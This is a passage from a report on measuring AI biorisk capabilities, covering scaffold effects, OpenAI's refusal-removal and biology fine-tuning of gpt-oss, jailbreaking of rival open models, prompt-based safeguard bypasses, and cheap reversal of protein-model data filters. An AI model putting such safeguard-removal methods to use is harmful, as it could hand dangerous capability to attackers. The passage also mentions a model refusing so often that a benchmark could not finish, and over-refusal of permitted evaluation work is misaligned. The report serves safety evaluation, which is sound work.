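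That figure comes from the literature review by Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a controlled comparison posted in June 2026. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models on 139 of its questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts per question, in three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between planning and acting.
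- Planner-actor-rater, in which the model takes three roles: it divides up the task, carries out each part, and reviews the progress.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh session.

The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. It leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models.

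| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

If the failed runs count as wrong answers, the gap on the harder questions falls from 28 points to 14 for Opus and from 22 to 10 for Sonnet. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the Claude models, that was true on the easier questions but not on the harder ones.

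Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, but the 28-point difference can't all be credited to the scaffold because the tools also differed. The ReAct setup had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. Only the two planning scaffolds, planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor, had identical tools. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 75.2% with the first and 86.0% with the second. GPT-5.5 barely changed between them on the easier questions, at 84.3% and 84.9%. A more elaborate scaffold can also make a model look worse. On the easier questions, Haiku's score fell to 22.6% with planner-then-executor, clearly below its results with both other scaffolds.

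More tool use didn't reliably improve results. On the harder questions, models in the ReAct setup made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 6.4 in the planner-then-executor setup, and they recovered from errors less often. Starace also expected planning ahead to help with questions that came with documents, but the data didn't support this. There were only 16 such questions, and some models already got nearly all or hardly any of them right.

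It is uncertain how much of this carries over to biology, so the 28-point difference should not simply be added to a virology score. GAIA questions have short answers that a program can check, and finding them mostly takes searching, reading files and calculating. They are more like SecureBio's literature questions than like troubleshooting a failed cell culture. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs, while dangerous-capability tests often use the highest reasoning setting. A model that already plans at length may gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan.

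The comparison does show that a score from a single scaffold can be more than ten points too low, even for a strong model, and that testers can't tell in advance which scaffold suits which model. Starace advises running at least one alternative, which would take little extra work for a developer concluding that a model lacks a biological capability.

Scaffolds may matter less when a verdict depends on how models compare. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds by Ndzomga (2026), in which the ranking of models stayed stable even though changing the scaffold made their exact scores harder to predict. If the same is true of biology tests, the choice of scaffold is a bigger problem for verdicts based on a fixed score.

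### What "with browsing" leaves out

OpenAI once reported that a version of o3 with refusals removed and with browsing scored 43% on the open-ended protocol questions, just above the median expert's 42%. In the ChatGPT agent report, the same version of o3, also with browsing, scored lower, and no model reached the expert median. OpenAI attributes the change to "further decontamination efforts". A summary would describe both results as "o3, refusals removed, with browsing", even though one is above the expert median and the other is below it.

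Readers need to know which sites the testers blocked, and why, to interpret a browsing result. Blocking pages that contain the answers makes the test fairer, but blocking dangerous pages can make the model look less capable than it would be for an attacker with an ordinary browser. SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent through the ChatGPT platform, and OpenAI's consumer version of the agent restricts access to some sites associated with harmful or illegal activity. If that restriction was active, it may have lowered the results on some tasks.

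"Browsing" can also refer to different software. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), deep research can search, click, scroll and read files, but OpenAI doesn't let it open or construct arbitrary web addresses, and its Python tool has no internet connection. ChatGPT agent can operate a visual browser and has a terminal with limited network access. It might therefore be able to use a scientific database that works only through an on-screen form, while deep research might not. A useful description covers the tools and the execution environment, including which packages the testers installed, whether the model could install more, and whether its code could reach the internet.

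Results also depend on how much a model has been trained to use its tools. OpenAI trained deep research on browsing tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, so the model had practised finding and combining information across many sites. If another model with the same browser but no such practice fails to find a paper, a reader can't tell whether more browser training would have solved the problem unless the report lists how much of that training the model had.

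The number of attempts can change a score more than any tool. In OpenAI's tests, deep research with browsing solved 29.6% of the professional-level hacking puzzles in a single attempt, and 70% when one success in 12 attempts was enough. The 12-attempt score is better suited to hacking than to biology, because an attacker can see at once whether a break-in worked, while checking a protocol can take weeks in a laboratory.

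Evaluators need to state their time and token limits and explain why they chose them. Meta allowed its model 15 minutes per attempt in its hacking tests and explained that successful attempts usually finished well before then, with negligible gains from waiting longer. The time limit therefore probably didn't cause the failures. If many attempts had still been making progress when time ran out, the limit would have been a reason to doubt a negative result.

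Testers should report how often the model used its tools. SecureBio noticed the change in ChatGPT agent because its staff were running the questions by hand and saw answers arrive after 15 seconds. In an automated test, the average number of tool calls per attempt would have revealed the same problem.

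## What did OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss show?

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Before publishing the weights, its researchers retrained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology, to estimate how capable an attacker might make it. On most tests the retrained model fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold. Wallace and colleagues published the study the same day, and it later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The study also covered hacking, but the model proved most capable in biology, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The findings apply to one model and to the training methods of mid-2025.

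### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can retrain a finished model extensively but can't build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch. (Anyone who could would have little use for gpt-oss.)

The attacker in this threat model is far more skilled than the novice in OpenAI's High threshold. But a novice can download a model that someone else retrained, and people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. The threat model does, however, limit how capable the attacker can be. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the weights, which would be out of scope.

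To imitate this attacker, OpenAI used its own most effective training methods, which few outsiders could match. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general science ability held up. They then gave it a web browser and trained it further on biology, focusing on its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They also tested intermediate versions as an ablation.

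### What each step added

The table gives scores in per cent on three of OpenAI's tests. The first four columns of scores are for gpt-oss, and each one after the first adds something to the one before it.

| Test | Released model | Refusals removed | Plus browsing | Plus biology training | o3 | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | about 20 |
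| Protocol debugging (ProtocolQA) | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The long-form questions cover the process of creating a biological threat, from idea to release, and an AI model grades the written answers. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score measured only the safeguard. After the researchers removed its refusals, it scored three times the expert baseline without a browser or any extra biology training.

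Wallace and colleagues plot the model's long-form score rising past the expert baseline during fine-tuning. Most of that rise came from the model no longer refusing, so the curve alone could make readers overestimate how much dangerous biology it was learning.

In the other two tests, the model has to work out what went wrong in an experiment, and it hardly ever refused. ProtocolQA uses published protocols with mistakes introduced. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this study from protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that are not online, so the model can't simply look up the answer with a browser.

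The fully fine-tuned model scored 1.7 points above the released one on ProtocolQA and 2.7 points above it on TroubleshootingBench. With 108 questions in the first test and 52 in the second, each gain amounts to fewer than two questions. On ProtocolQA, removing refusals lowered the score by four points, and adding the browser and the biology training more than made up that loss. The drop may be noise or damage from the training that removed refusals. Either way, a tester who had used only the refusal-removed version would have reported a lower score than the released model's.

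In explaining why fine-tuning helped less with hacking, Wallace and colleagues write that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. This is true of the long-form questions, where those two steps account for 66.9 of the 71.5 points gained. It fits the debugging tests less well. On TroubleshootingBench, the biology training added slightly more than either of the other steps, though all three gains were tiny. The researchers also added the steps in only one order, and a different order might have divided the gains differently.

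The small size of the gains matters more to the negative verdict than their source. After all the fine-tuning, the model still scored 25.8 points below the expert baseline on ProtocolQA and 10.7 points below it on TroubleshootingBench. Each shortfall is about ten times the gain from the biology training. Evidence of this kind can support an upper limit on the elicitation gap, at least for more training of the same sort.

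Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while OpenAI describes it as the consensus of 19 scientists and puts the median expert at 42%. The fine-tuned model scored below both figures, but only 13.8 points below the median. ProtocolQA was particularly important because, as METR points out, it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already passed the expert baseline.

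### Two closer results

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the only one of the study's four internal tests on which it scored higher. However, OpenAI's model card lists o3 as the best performer on the same test. The model card used the final release version, while Wallace and colleagues used a slightly earlier one, which may explain the difference. It is safest to call the result a tie.

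SecureBio ran four further tests, on handling pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and specialist knowledge that few biologists have. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. The virology test normally includes laboratory photographs, but gpt-oss can't process images, so every model took a text-only version with 101 questions.

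SecureBio also tested the models on biological design problems and agentic tasks, and its staff probed the models manually. OpenAI reports that in this wider assessment the fine-tuned model was less reliable than o3 and its answers had less depth. An average of question-and-answer scores could easily obscure that difference. OpenAI also says that the browsing setup used for DeepSeek introduced some uncertainty, so the lead of 3 to 5 points may partly reflect how well each model could use its browser.

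### Why majority voting did not help

On the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer each question independently and took a majority vote, but this did not improve the model's score.

Voting helps when a model knows the answer but sometimes slips, because its mistakes scatter across the other options. It doesn't help when most copies make the same mistake. Combining answers did help the human experts on this test. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, while the experts' most common answers scored 80%. Experts may know things their colleagues don't, whereas copies of one model have largely the same gaps in their knowledge.

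The result rules out one easy way of raising the score on a multiple-choice test. It has little bearing on the two debugging tests because they require written answers, which are rarely identical and so can't be counted like votes. An attacker might instead generate several answers and have another model pick the best. Wallace and colleagues mention this among the methods that could have improved performance.

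### Did o3 have a browser?

Much of the case for release depends on the comparison with o3, so it matters whether o3 had the same tools. Wallace and colleagues describe o3 in the main text only as a version with refusals removed. They label it in their results chart as having browsing, which OpenAI confirms in the model card.

Both models could browse, so browser access can't explain why gpt-oss trailed o3 by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench. The comparison favoured gpt-oss, because only gpt-oss had received extra biology training for the study. It still scored lower than o3 on three of the four internal tests, so the finding that it was weaker is fairly convincing.

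The finding is less informative about how far gpt-oss was from being dangerous. OpenAI had judged o3 to be close to the High threshold but below it. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, it had treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, even though the agent scored much like o3 on the automated tests. A model slightly weaker than o3 may therefore have been only slightly below the threshold.

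Wallace and colleagues also used o3 with its refusals removed to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Even if o3 and a retrained gpt-oss scored the same, o3 would be less useful to an attacker, because OpenAI can monitor o3's users and close their accounts.

### The rival open models

OpenAI also tested whether gpt-oss would give attackers capabilities they couldn't already get from other open-weight models. It compared gpt-oss with three such models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

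| Test | gpt-oss, released | gpt-oss, fully fine-tuned | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen 3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | 0.0 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 |
| Protocol debugging (ProtocolQA) | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

Unlike gpt-oss, the rival models were not fine-tuned and had no browser in these tests. When a rival refused to answer, Wallace and colleagues used jailbreak prompts and repeated attempts. They acknowledge that this setup underestimates what the rivals could do in the worst case.

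That bias makes some conclusions easier to trust than others. If DeepSeek can match the fine-tuned gpt-oss on long-form questions without any of the same help, gpt-oss adds little there. It may add even less than the scores suggest, because fine-tuning could raise DeepSeek's score too. Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that a rival that outperformed their model is probably more capable, because most of the differences in setup favoured their own.

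But the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the best open model already was, because an attacker could retrain whichever model responds best, and OpenAI retrained only one of the four. Qwen with a browser and biology training might have scored above o3, or it might have gained as little on the debugging tests as gpt-oss did. Readers can see that this is unknown because the researchers stated which models they had fine-tuned. If they had published only the scores, the second table would look like an ordinary ranking.

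Even before fine-tuning, gpt-oss outscored all three rivals on the debugging tests. Wallace and colleagues describe its lead on TroubleshootingBench as statistically significant for both the released and the fine-tuned versions. They conclude that gpt-oss may slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models without substantially advancing them. That fairly summarizes the tests taken together, but the lead was in protocol debugging, the skill that had kept the model below High. A few points there might matter more than a few points on long-form questions, where every open model already scored far above the experts. The fine-tuned version's lead might come partly from browsing, which the rivals lacked, though browsing added only 3.1 points for gpt-oss on one debugging test and 0.9 on the other.

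The choice of comparison models also mattered. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek, and added Qwen and Kimi when they came out partway through the work. It says adding them confirmed that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. In the table, neither model beats DeepSeek on debugging, but they made more difference on other tests. Kimi, for example, scored about the same as the fine-tuned gpt-oss on tacit knowledge. SecureBio finished its analysis before Qwen and Kimi came out, so it compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek.

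### What the researchers did not try

The study's title refers to estimating the worst case, but Wallace and colleagues give three main reasons why they may not have reached the model's maximum capability.

OpenAI describes the training data as fairly small and incomplete in the skills it covered. A low score after training on it could mean that the model can't learn the skill, or that it needed more or better examples. Experts have to select such material carefully, so it was hard for OpenAI to collect and would be hard for an attacker too. Small gains on the debugging tests are therefore stronger evidence about an attacker with similar data than about one with a large private collection.

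OpenAI also kept the scaffolds simple. In biology the model had a browser, but no elaborate system for dividing up the work or keeping track of progress. An outside reviewer recommended generating several attempts on every test and choosing the best one. OpenAI decided against it because it expected little further gain from rerunning everything. Its evidence came from hacking, where none of the extra methods it tried added more than four points. Biology may be similar, but Starace's later comparison found differences of more than ten points between scaffolds on general research tasks. A gain of that size on TroubleshootingBench would bring the fine-tuned model close to the benchmark's 36.4% expert baseline.

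The third reason is that the model lacked some knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of its original training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues did not restore the filtered documents before testing, and they accept that doing so might have raised the scores.

Wallace and colleagues looked for signs that the cut in training data had weakened gpt-oss. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o4-mini, which was trained without that cut and performs about as well on general benchmarks. After they removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way, it also scored about the same as gpt-oss on biology. They suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little in the short term from more biology training of that kind. But the comparison concerns the reduced datasets and doesn't isolate the effect of the hazardous documents. It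 is also indirect, because other differences between the models may have offset any effect of the cut.

All three omissions could make the fine-tuned score too low. OpenAI's training methods could make it too high, since they were probably better than the assumed attacker's. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. OpenAI also left estimating the cost of such fine-tuning to later work, so readers can't tell how much of the assumed seven-figure budget an attacker would need to reproduce the result.

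OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology even after this fine-tuning. The evidence supports that conclusion reasonably well for an attacker in August 2025 with roughly the assumed resources, mainly because the model stayed well below experts at debugging and its debugging score changed little when OpenAI trained it on that skill. The evidence is weaker for an attacker with a much better scaffold or much better data, and it will weaken further as methods improve.

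### Marginal and absolute risk

In the ICLR version of their abstract, Wallace and colleagues say the results led them to believe that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited. The claim concerns marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available. Absolute risk is the danger of everything people can do with the model, including what they could have done with other tools.

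There is a good argument for considering marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to that of models already available. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, withholding another does little to stop an attacker and deprives researchers and companies of a useful tool.

But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could raise open models to High or even Critical without any single release making a clear jump. Suppose the danger line on some test is 60 and the best open model scores 50. Four developers in turn each release a model that scores 3 points more than the last. The scores go from 53 to 56, 59 and 62, and each developer can say that its own model barely changed anything. (These numbers are invented.)

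Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of the study's tests have margins of error several points wide, so a 3-point increase may be indistinguishable from no increase. If every developer treats a difference within the margin of error as zero, the increases can add up without anyone reporting one. Comparing each new model with a fixed reference, such as the expert baseline or the best open model of a particular year, would show the accumulated change.

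Test scores can also miss part of the marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues note that models may differ in how easy they are to run and fine-tune, or in how often they hallucinate. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, according to OpenAI. That makes it practical for small groups with little hardware.

Besides making the marginal comparison, OpenAI tested whether the fine-tuned model reached High. The two tests may give different results for future releases. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open models could reach High if capabilities keep improving at a similar pace. A developer could then truthfully report that its model adds almost nothing to what people can already download, even though the model had reached High.

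## Do other open-weight releases report worst-case fine-tuning?

OpenAI's gpt-oss study looks like an exception. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the testing of 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Most existing tests assume that the developer keeps control of the weights, so the paper proposes four practices for open-weight models and checks each family against them. One family followed all four, and most followed none.

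A family could fall short on any of the four practices, so the count doesn't show how many developers tried worst-case fine-tuning. It also leaves out newer models such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

The advice to developers on worst-case fine-tuning is clearer than their practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include an analysis of harms under malicious fine-tuning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards and governance, includes performance after adversarial fine-tuning among the things to evaluate before release. One reason for this advice is that the safeguards on released weights seldom resist tampering. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists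 no tamper-resistant safeguards for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma models or xAI's Grok 1.

### What outside testers did instead

The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking and biology tasks. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful applications. Refusals therefore can't have lowered its score on those tasks, and a version with refusals removed would probably have scored much the same, though training on biology might still have raised the score.

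The comparison with the closed models is less certain. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. If Opus also refused some of the biology tasks, its score there was too low, and GLM-5.2 is further behind than it appears.

Researchers at RAND have also tested several open-weight models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, described the study in an October 2026 interview. Her team found that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was easy and cheap. Guerra doesn't name the models or the tests, or say whether the team gave the models tools or trained them on biology. She also doesn't say whether the frontier models could still refuse requests, which could have made the open models look better by comparison.

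Guerra cautions that getting information out of a model is one small step towards an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. She says that whole path is hard to test, so researchers rely on tests of parts of it.

Removing refusals is less certain to work on frontier-scale models and can damage them, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out.

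Other outsiders have tested safeguards without measuring a model's biological capability. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security company Mindgard describes bypassing the restrictions on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by prompting, without retraining it. The model then produced dangerous material, including some about biological weapons. CBS doesn't report whether the biological material was accurate, so the result shows that the safeguard was weak but not how capable the model is in biology.

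Government testers have concentrated on risks other than biological ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), concerns hacking. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counts five other CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026. It highlights their findings of security vulnerabilities, weak safeguards and agreement with the views of the Chinese Communist Party. A government test of one of these models may therefore not have covered biology.

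The table lists the conditions of these tests alongside those of two developers' tests. "No" means the tester's method left the step out. "Unconfirmed" means only that the step is not known to have happened.

| Model and tester | Biology tested? | Refusals removed? | Trained further on biology? | Tools given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a worst case | Browser |
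| Code World Model, Meta | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes, in two biology tests |
| GLM-5.2, SaferAI | Yes | Unconfirmed, but it refused no biology task | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Several open models, RAND | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Kimi 2.6, Mindgard | Dangerous output, no score | No, bypassed by prompting | No | Unconfirmed |
| Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI | Unconfirmed, focus on hacking | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

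The table does not cover the developers' own reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Muse Glimmer or Mistral Large 4, so it provides no evidence about what those companies tested.

Readers can discount a result if the developer says it did no fine-tuning, but if the developer doesn't say either way, readers are left with the guesswork described earlier.

### Filtering as an alternative

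Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data, the large collection of text or biological sequences from which the model first learns. Filtering ought to be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because refusal leaves the knowledge in place.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology from language models' data before training. The models kept their general abilities but did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens.

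That barrier is far higher than the one trained refusals present, but it looks much lower when measured in dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter on the earlier study's 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost less than $100 in computing. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training material, which may not be true, and some attackers would lack the skill to use it.

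Fine-tuning may not be necessary to get around a filter. A filtered model can sometimes use information supplied in its context, a weakness for which Maiwald and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance*. Testers who want to know how well a filter works therefore also need to try the model with a browser.

Filtering is especially important for specialised biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, because most have no other safeguard. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that only 1.4% of notable specialised models have any safeguards, compared with 95% of frontier language models. One exception is Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data.

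*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) noted that no one had fully assessed how well filtering in biological models holds up against an adversary who can fine-tune them, and it introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval. Scale AI, which took part in the research, warns in its summary of one finding that harmful knowledge may persist inside a filtered model and that common techniques can recover it.

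Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral sequences that its developers had excluded from its training data. This partly restored the capabilities of concern, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. But there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so outsiders can't tell how much capability the filter removed or what share fine-tuning restored.

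### The UK study of protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, from UK AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions, built the missing comparison in October 2026. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models. These models read a protein as a chain of amino acids and learn by predicting hidden amino acids. The team trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size, it trained one model on the full data and others on filtered data, so any difference between them should come mainly from the filter.

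The filters removed progressively more:

- proteins from viruses that infect humans
- proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes
- proteins from all viruses
- proteins from all viruses, plus close relatives of those proteins in other organisms

The team then compared the models on three tasks, using both viral and non-viral proteins. In the first, the models predicted hidden amino acids, as they had in training. In the second, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the team checked the rankings against laboratory measurements. In the third, the models predicted which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds.

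Filtering made the models worse at all three on viral proteins, but they kept some ability at each. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained without any viral proteins. On the mutation task, its average rank correlation with 31 sets of viral measurements was 0.124 lower than the unfiltered model's. (A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.) On 186 sets of non-viral measurements, it did about as well as the unfiltered model. Its predictions of contacts were 2.8 percentage points less precise on viral proteins and 0.6 points more precise on the others.

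Filtering had a larger effect in larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. The filtered model still got almost all of the improvement on non-viral proteins. A developer of a larger model might therefore expect filtering to remove more of the dangerous ability and leave the useful ability alone.

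But the losses were uneven. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the 3-billion-parameter model's loss on the hidden-amino-acid task, counting only the families with enough test sequences. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that the filter had reduced performance on mutations. Two other families barely changed. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so they had more performance to lose there. If a model was never good at a virus, filtering out all of that virus's proteins can make little measurable difference.

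The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. On the hidden-amino-acid and mutation tasks, the models returned to the average level of unfiltered models of the same size. The most expensive case, the hidden-amino-acid task at 3 billion parameters, cost an estimated $47 to $79 in computing. This excludes the cost of finding and preparing the sequences, although Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant data is public.

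Recovery varied between sets of measurements. By the end of the fine-tuning, the correlation for every set was within 0.136 of the unfiltered model's. That margin is larger than the average loss from filtering, so a few sets may not have recovered much. The models also became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was about a tenth the size of the viral gap that the training had closed.

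Even fine-tuning on permitted data restored some of the ability that filtering had removed. When the team fine-tuned the largest filtered model on non-viral laboratory measurements only, its average correlation on viral tests rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viruses, the same training closed 33% of the gap. Someone doing ordinary protein research could recover some of the lost ability unintentionally. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and still scored much higher.

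The study has several limitations. The team trained only one copy of each model, so some of the differences between sizes may be chance. None of the tasks measures the ability to cause harm, and ESM-2 models are rather weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models. The training was shorter than for the original ESM-2, and the filter's effect was still growing when it ended, so the filter might have weakened a fully trained model more. However, the filter may also be easier to undo than the study found, because the team tried only one method of attack and others may take fewer resources. Recovery took more resources in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a real obstacle for much larger ones.

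### Why a filtered model needs a fine-tuning test

Filtering can make a negative verdict look stronger without making the model much safer. It lowers S(c₀), the score the testers obtain, but may hardly change S*, the best score within the attacker's reach, if the attacker can retrain the model and has the missing data. The elicitation gap then widens, and testing the released version would not reveal this.

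In the protein study, the largest filtered model had an average correlation of 0.141 on one group of viral tests, while the unfiltered model's works out at about 0.26. A developer who tested only the filtered model would report the lower figure, but an attacker who could spend $80 and find the right sequences should be able to get close to the higher one.

A filtered model and an unfiltered model can also get the same low score for different reasons. The unfiltered model was trained on the relevant data, so its low score suggests that the task is hard for a model of its kind, while the filtered model might learn the task quickly once it has the data. The filtered model's low score is therefore less reliable without a fine-tuning test. This was one of the weaknesses of the gpt-oss study, since OpenAI did not give the model the documents it had filtered out.

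Filtering still has some value as a safeguard. GovAI says it slows or deters attackers, who have historically needed time and skill to fine-tune a model. In the protein study, when the team removed only some viral families, the models mostly got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the rest. This suggests that a model can't easily infer a missing family from the others, so keeping an especially dangerous dataset private could make the lost capability harder to recover. A developer who relies on this would have to show that attackers can't get the data.

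The fine-tuning test should also include a comparison with an unfiltered model where one exists. Otherwise, a low score after fine-tuning could mean either that the filter's effect survived or that the model would have scored low even without filtering. Maiwald and colleagues could distinguish these explanations because they had trained both versions.

### Can small developers afford it?

University laboratories and start-ups lack the money and staff to repeat OpenAI's gpt-oss study. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that the computing cost of fine-tuning makes such tests particularly challenging across the thousands of existing open models. It calls for shared infrastructure to test models at scale.

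For a developer testing its own model, computing is probably the smaller part of the problem. Pretraining the largest model in the protein study took roughly 5,700 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations), by the usual rule of thumb for estimating training compute. Undoing the filter took at most 24 exaFLOPs, less than half of 1% as much, so a developer that could afford the pretraining could also afford this step. Both would cost more for a language model.

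People and data cost more, because someone has to choose the training material, write questions whose answers aren't online, and judge whether the model's advice would work. A developer who wants to compare against an unfiltered model also has to pretrain a second one, which Maiwald and colleagues call expensive even at their scale.

Testing also costs more when a filter is hard to undo. The protein team needed only one successful method to show that the filter was easy to undo. If it had failed, it would have had to make further attempts, which small developers are the least able to afford.

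Supporters of open weights reply that outsiders can do the testing, because anyone can download the model and try to break it without the developer's permission or money. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight language models and found that people could tamper with the safeguards of all of them. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a version of this argument in a letter that CBS News quotes, writing that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells closed models, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

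Both sides have a point. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* accepts that open weights let independent researchers stress-test models directly, but warns that the dangers may become clear only after a major misuse. Outside testing after release can correct a wrong verdict for readers and regulators, but it can't undo the decision that relied on that verdict or fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded.

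Testing before the weights are published would avoid this, and one way to arrange it is to release the model first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and UK AISI and CAISI did their hacking assessment in between. Eleven days might be enough for a set of biology questions but would be very short for worst-case fine-tuning. Testers would also need the weights, or some other way to retrain the model, before the public got the weights.

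Outsiders can add a browser or train a model on biology without the developer's help, but they can't tell which documents the developer filtered out unless it discloses the filter. They knew what was missing from Evo 2's training data, but had no unfiltered model for comparison. Outsiders will also tend to test popular models, so a small laboratory's model may get no outside test, however dangerous it might become after retraining.

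Outside experts can also check the developer's plan. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss, based on an early draft with preliminary results. METR did not assess the model's overall capability or whether OpenAI should release the weights. Such a review would help a small developer avoid an obviously weak test, but the developer would still have to run the test itself.

A developer that lacks the resources for any of this testing can at least state that it did no worst-case fine-tuning, describe in general terms what it filtered, and make no claim about what a retrained version could do. Doing so takes almost no effort and gives outside testers somewhere to start.

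## What do reporting standards and laws ask for?

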